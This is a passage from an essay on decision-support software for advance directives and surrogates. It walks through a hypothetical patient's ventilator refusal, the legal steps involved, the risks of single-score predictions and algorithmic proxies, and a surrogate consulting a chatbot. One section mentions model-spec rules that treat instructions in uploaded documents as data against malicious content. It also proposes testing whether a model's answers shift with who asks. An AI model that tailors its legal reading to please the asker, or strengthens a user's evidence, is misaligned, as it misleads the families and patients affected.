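1. CAPACITY: can the patient make this decision now?
     yes      -> ask her, and stop
     disputed -> PEOPLE: assess her capacity
     no       -> step 2

2. REVOCATION: did she cancel or replace the instruction
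   while she had the capacity to do so?
     yes      -> use what she said later, wherever the two conflict
     disputed -> mark OPEN, and run the remaining steps both ways
     no       -> keep the instruction

3. APPLICABILITY: does the instruction cover this condition
   and this treatment?
     yes      -> step 4
     unclear  -> ask for the surrogate's interpretation
                 PEOPLE: is it reasonable?
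     no       -> step 5

4. LEEWAY: did she let this surrogate depart from the
   instruction in this direction?
     yes      -> the surrogate may depart within those limits
     no       -> apply the local rule on binding instructions

5. OTHER WISHES: what else did she want?
     a later direction, given with capacity -> return to step 2
     a wish that conflicts with an applicable instruction,
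       where local law does not rank them   -> mark OPEN
     other wishes, and no instruction applies -> follow them
     nothing known, and no instruction applies -> best interests

6. AUTHORITY: who may decide, and is that person willing to
   follow the duties that the law imposes?
     nobody, or a deadlock -> PEOPLE

7. HANDOVER: would any OPEN question change the treatment,
   or does the surrogate reject an instruction that binds her?
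     yes      -> PEOPLE: doctors, then ethics service, then court
     no       -> show the result and the sources behind it
```

The system can compare dates and detect a blank box, but it can't establish whether Ruth recognizes her daughter or whether a remembered remark was meant as an instruction. It should refer those questions to a named clinician and record the answer with the reason.

The program needs settings for both the place where the patient signed the directive and the place where the patient is treated. Under Utah's version of the Uniform Law Commission's act, a directive from another state is valid if it met that state's requirements, but Utah doctors interpret it under Utah law. If Ruth signed her form in Georgia and fell ill in Utah, the program would use Georgia's rules to check her signature and Utah's to determine whether her refusal binds her daughter. Statutes change,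 so lawyers have to maintain these settings, and each version needs a date.

The procedure must also be able to restart. If a patient objects to a finding that she lacks capacity, Utah's version suspends her agent's power to decide until a second examiner or a court confirms the finding. If Ruth told a nurse that she could make up her own mind, the program should return to step 1, even if the daughter had already given the doctors a decision.

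In Step 2, the system works out which treatment would follow from each account, because some disputes make no difference to treatment. If the doctors would do the same thing either way, they don't have to decide whether the daughter is telling the truth.

### Ruth's two variants

The table shows what the program should display if the settings follow the 2023 act and the doctors have found that Ruth cannot make this decision.

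| | Variant A: Ruth recognizes her daughter | Variant B: Ruth recognizes nobody |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict | Ruth refused ventilation in a described condition; her agent requests it for two weeks | The same |
| Does the refusal apply? | Not on the ordinary reading of "and" | Yes, as written |
| Evidence for a ventilator | Reported conversation, present contentment, treatable illness | Reported conversation |
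| Evidence against | She may have meant to avoid advanced dementia generally; ventilation could distress her | Signed refusal; no leeway on the form |
| If she changed her mind with capacity | Offer the ventilator | Offer the ventilator |
| If she did not | Her daughter decides from her other wishes or best interests, and may choose the ventilator | Do not ventilate |
| Open question | Is her daughter's reading of the form reasonable? | Did Ruth, with capacity, direct that doctors use a ventilator for an illness like this? |
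| Who answers | The treating doctors | The treating doctors, with the ethics service if the dispute continues |

In variant A, the doctors don't have to settle whether the account of the conversation is true, because they have good reason to offer the ventilator either way. In variant B, their decision to treat her depends on that question, so the program should put it at the top of the screen, along with evidence the doctors could still look for, such as an assessment of Ruth's capacity from around the time of the conversation.

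Variant B leaves Ruth's contentment out of the evidence because the act does not let her daughter consider best interests once the refusal applies. The program should still show it, under a heading such as "Ruth now". Some of the people caring for her will think the law is wrong to exclude it, and they should be able to say so openly instead of finding a doubtful reason why the refusal does not apply. Ruth's contentment would also matter if the program were set to Georgia's rule, under which her daughter's decision would normally prevail over the form. The program would then display a different result from the same evidence.

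### Why not one score?

A developer could replace all of this with an estimate of the chance that Ruth would refuse the ventilator. Suppose the estimate is 65%, as in the earlier calculation after her daughter disagreed. The program would still need a threshold for acting on that estimate, and data about Ruth's preferences can't determine what the threshold should be.

Call the chance that she would refuse *p*, the harm of wrongly withholding the ventilator *W*, and the harm of wrongly imposing it *T*. Withholding has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and treating has an expected harm of *p* × *T*. Withholding is the less harmful choice when

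*p* > *W* / (*W* + *T*)

If wrongly withholding treatment and wrongly giving it are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a program with an estimate of 65% would recommend withholding. If wrongly withholding is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and the program would recommend treatment based on the same estimate. The recommendation therefore depends on a value judgment about how bad each mistake is, which the doctors never see.

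Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly recommending against resuscitation is worse than wrongly recommending it, because clinicians and families can still review a decision to treat. Ahmad therefore suggests penalizing that error more heavily in training. *Cruzan* applied the same reasoning about irreversible mistakes, and it makes sense for a patient whose values nobody knows. But people disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who refuses a ventilator in a condition like Ruth's may do so because she thinks being kept alive in it would be worse than dying too early. Her form was meant to record that judgment, and a developer who sets one penalty for every patient overrides it.

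A score also doesn't show what kind of dispute the doctors face. An estimate of 65% could mean that they doubt what Ruth's form covers or that they doubt her daughter's memory, and they would call different people in each case. And a score can't show whether a patient gave her daughter leeway to decide, because giving that leeway doesn't change how likely the patient is to want a ventilator.

Defenders of scoring can fairly argue that doctors already weigh evidence in their heads, and do it inconsistently. A program could use the same weights for everyone, and researchers could check whether its estimates were accurate. That supports using a score for a narrow question, such as how often patients with similar values have accepted a short period of ventilation. Doctors could see the estimate beside the other evidence.

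### The case for a system that recommends

The best argument for a recommendation is that carefully displaying both sides may not help resolve the disagreement. Ruth's daughter is frightened, the doctor is tired, and both already know that they disagree. Clinicians often give in to insistent relatives, so a neutral display could in practice favor the relative at the bedside. Ruth can't argue for her own wishes, and a recommendation could support her doctor in arguing for them.

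A recommendation might also help surrogates. David Wendler, one of the PPP's designers, told Kusterbeck that surrogates feel responsible for a death if they stop treatment and guilty about the patient's suffering if they continue it. He suggests that a doctor could tell the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think the patient would want something else. Surrogates with no idea what the patient wanted would then not have to make the whole decision themselves, though any who had discussed dialysis with the patient could still direct the treatment.

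In *When Medical AI Works Well*, the bioethicist Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026) questions whether people remain as free to disagree as this suggests. She argues that a recommendation frames the case before the doctor has judged it, and that rejecting it then requires a justification that accepting it does not. If the outcome is bad, a doctor who followed the software shares the blame with the hospital and the vendor, while one who rejected it may look reckless. De Melo-Martín offers no data on how doctors behave, but her argument suggests a drawback of Wendler's proposal. A grieving son who vaguely senses that his father would have wanted dialysis may say nothing, because he can't give a reason that seems good enough to set against a computer's recommendation.

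Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what the surrogate has to argue against. Someone who wants to depart from Ruth's signed refusal should have to give a reason, because Ruth made a decision. Nobody owes the same deference to an estimate of what women like her tend to want. In variant B, the program should therefore not display an estimate such as "Do not ventilate: 65%". It could reasonably display a recommendation such as "Follow the refusal unless you find that Ruth replaced it", so that the doctors know where the law puts the burden of proof.

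Wendler's proposal is stronger for patients with no directive, particularly when the surrogate has asked for help. A hospital could protect surrogates who know something about the patient's wishes by asking for their own account before showing them the prediction.

### Can software be the agent?

Some patients may want to go further and put a program in charge. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical service, CareDecider, that patients appoint by signing a power of attorney. In the paper's example, a woman in a coma has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had described herself as strongly religious, and 97% of the service's strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she wants it too.

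She could not make that appointment under the 2023 act, because an agent has to be an "individual", which Utah's version defines as an adult or an emancipated minor. The rest of Utah's statute also assumes a human decision-maker. If staff cannot find an agent, a guardian or anyone on the list of default surrogates, they can, with an ethics committee's agreement, appoint a physician who is not treating the patient.

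The act still lets a patient give instructions on how someone should make and communicate decisions about her care, and whom they should consult. Ruth could have written, "Before deciding, my daughter should look at what the program predicts," and her daughter would then have a duty to look. An instruction to *obey* the program is more doubtful, because it would come close to making the program Ruth's agent.

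McElfresh and colleagues also describe PrefList, which could use the same model as CareDecider for a different purpose. The model selects questions for patients while they can still answer them, and doctors later see only their answers. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission is asked whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month.

This would have helped Ruth more than any prediction could now. Eight years ago, a program could have asked whether she meant all three losses or any one of them, whether her refusal covered a treatable infection, and whether her daughter could depart from it. But PrefList may choose poor questions for people unlike those in its training data, and nobody would notice because the answers would still be in the patient's own words. McElfresh and colleagues leave open how to resolve a conflict between a patient's computer-assisted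 directive and the agent she appointed. If she understood and approved the text, it should have the same standing as one she wrote with a lawyer's help.

### Patients with thinner records

A system that treats documents as the best evidence will work best for people who have them. McElfresh and colleagues note that advance care planning is less common in the United States among people who are poorer, less educated or not white. If a man told his family and his pastor what he wanted but never signed anything, a program that puts documents first might show nothing for him. Under the 2023 act, what he said may be an instruction as valid as Ruth's. The program should prompt staff to ask about spoken instructions and display the answers as prominently as a scanned document.

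Records can also distort predictions about groups. As Ahmad points out, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which may reflect mistrust of hospitals, poor communication, or different values. A model trained on these orders would reproduce the difference. Forcing it to recommend them at equal rates across groups would remove the difference even where it reflects what patients want. Neither approach shows whether a particular Black patient wants resuscitation, which is another reason group estimates should not outweigh anything the patient said.

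Ahmad also warns of a "frozen self" error, in which a system presents outdated values as current ones. Dating every entry reduces that risk for patients who keep talking to their doctors, but it helps less when a patient rarely sees a doctor and her latest entry may be ten years old. Ahmad proposes letting families and clinicians appeal a recommendation for human deliberation, preferably with an ethics committee. Hospitals would have to make appeals easy to request, or they would be used least by the families most likely to need them.

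### When a surrogate asks a chatbot

Ruth's daughter may never see the hospital's software, but she might photograph the directive, upload it to a general-purpose AI assistant on her phone, and ask how to get her mother onto a ventilator. The daughter would then be the assistant's user, and Ruth would not be part of the conversation.

Developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranked instructions from OpenAI first, then those from the developer of an application, then those from the user. Models were to treat instructions inside an uploaded document as information, with no authority of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach, under which Claude should also care about the wellbeing of people whose instructions it is not following. Such rules help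 stop a malicious email or web page from taking control of an assistant. But in this case they reverse the legal position, because the assistant receives the daughter's request as an instruction and Ruth's directive as information, while under the 2023 act the directive binds the daughter.

Still, the assistant should not simply follow the form, because it has not examined Ruth and can't tell whether her refusal applies. But her daughter has a legal duty to put Ruth's wishes first, and the assistant can serve both women by helping her carry it out. It should tell her plainly that she may not override a refusal that applies just because she disagrees with it. It can also help her prepare questions for the doctors, explain what a time-limited trial is, and respond to her distress if she is struggling to accept that her mother may die.

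The assistant should not help the daughter make her evidence sound stronger than it is. If she types, "Mom said she might try a ventilator. Make that sound more definite," the assistant should help her write down what she remembers, including the "might". She is entitled to know the law, but the assistant should ask what Ruth said before explaining it. If the daughter first learns that a later instruction cancels the refusal only if Ruth gave a clear direction while she had capacity, she may come to remember a clear direction.

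The experiments described earlier do not show whether language models behave this way, because none of them paired a signed refusal with a surrogate who contradicted it and then varied who was asking. A direct test would give a model the same facts from the daughter, from a brother who wants the refusal followed, and from the doctor. If the model's answer about whether the refusal applies changed with the person asking, relatives who disagree could each arrive at the hospital with an AI system's support.

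The test should also include the reverse case, in which Ruth's directive asked for treatment and her daughter wanted to stop it. When a patient has dementia, the public is more willing to follow a refusal of treatment than a request for it, and a model trained on human writing may show the same tendency.

### Who is responsible?

The 2023 act gives immunity to clinicians who rely in good faith on a surrogate or a directive, but not for relying on a prediction. If Ruth's doctors ventilated her in variant B only because a program estimated that she would now agree, they would be following neither her directive nor a decision by someone authorized to make it.

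Georgia's *Alicea* case suggests a similar limit on software that interprets directives. A doctor who let a program decide whether the burdens of treatment outweighed its benefits, without calling the agent, would have much the same difficulty claiming immunity as the surgeon in that case.

Decision-support software may also have to meet medical-device rules. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software if, among other conditions, it supports a health professional and lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that shows Ruth's form, her daughter's words and the legal rule it applied is well suited to meet the review condition. A fine-tuned predictor whose answer nobody can trace would have difficulty meeting it. A tool made for surrogates falls outside the exemption because its users are not professionals. In the European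 Union, the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software in its highest risk class if the treatment decisions it informs could cause death. Under both sets of rules, someone must first decide whether software that reports or predicts a patient's *wishes* is a medical device, and the answer may differ between a program that displays a directive and one that recommends stopping treatment.

The National Academies listed accountability and human oversight among the issues to explore in its *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* webinars, scheduled for October 2026, and did not plan to issue formal recommendations. A hospital that installs a decision-support system before anyone settles these issues should name the person who maintains its legal settings and keep a copy of what each doctor saw. If the program displayed Ruth's refusal as not applicable because someone had entered "recognizes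 family" from a six-month-old note, the hospital could then find out who entered it and whether any doctor had checked it with Ruth.
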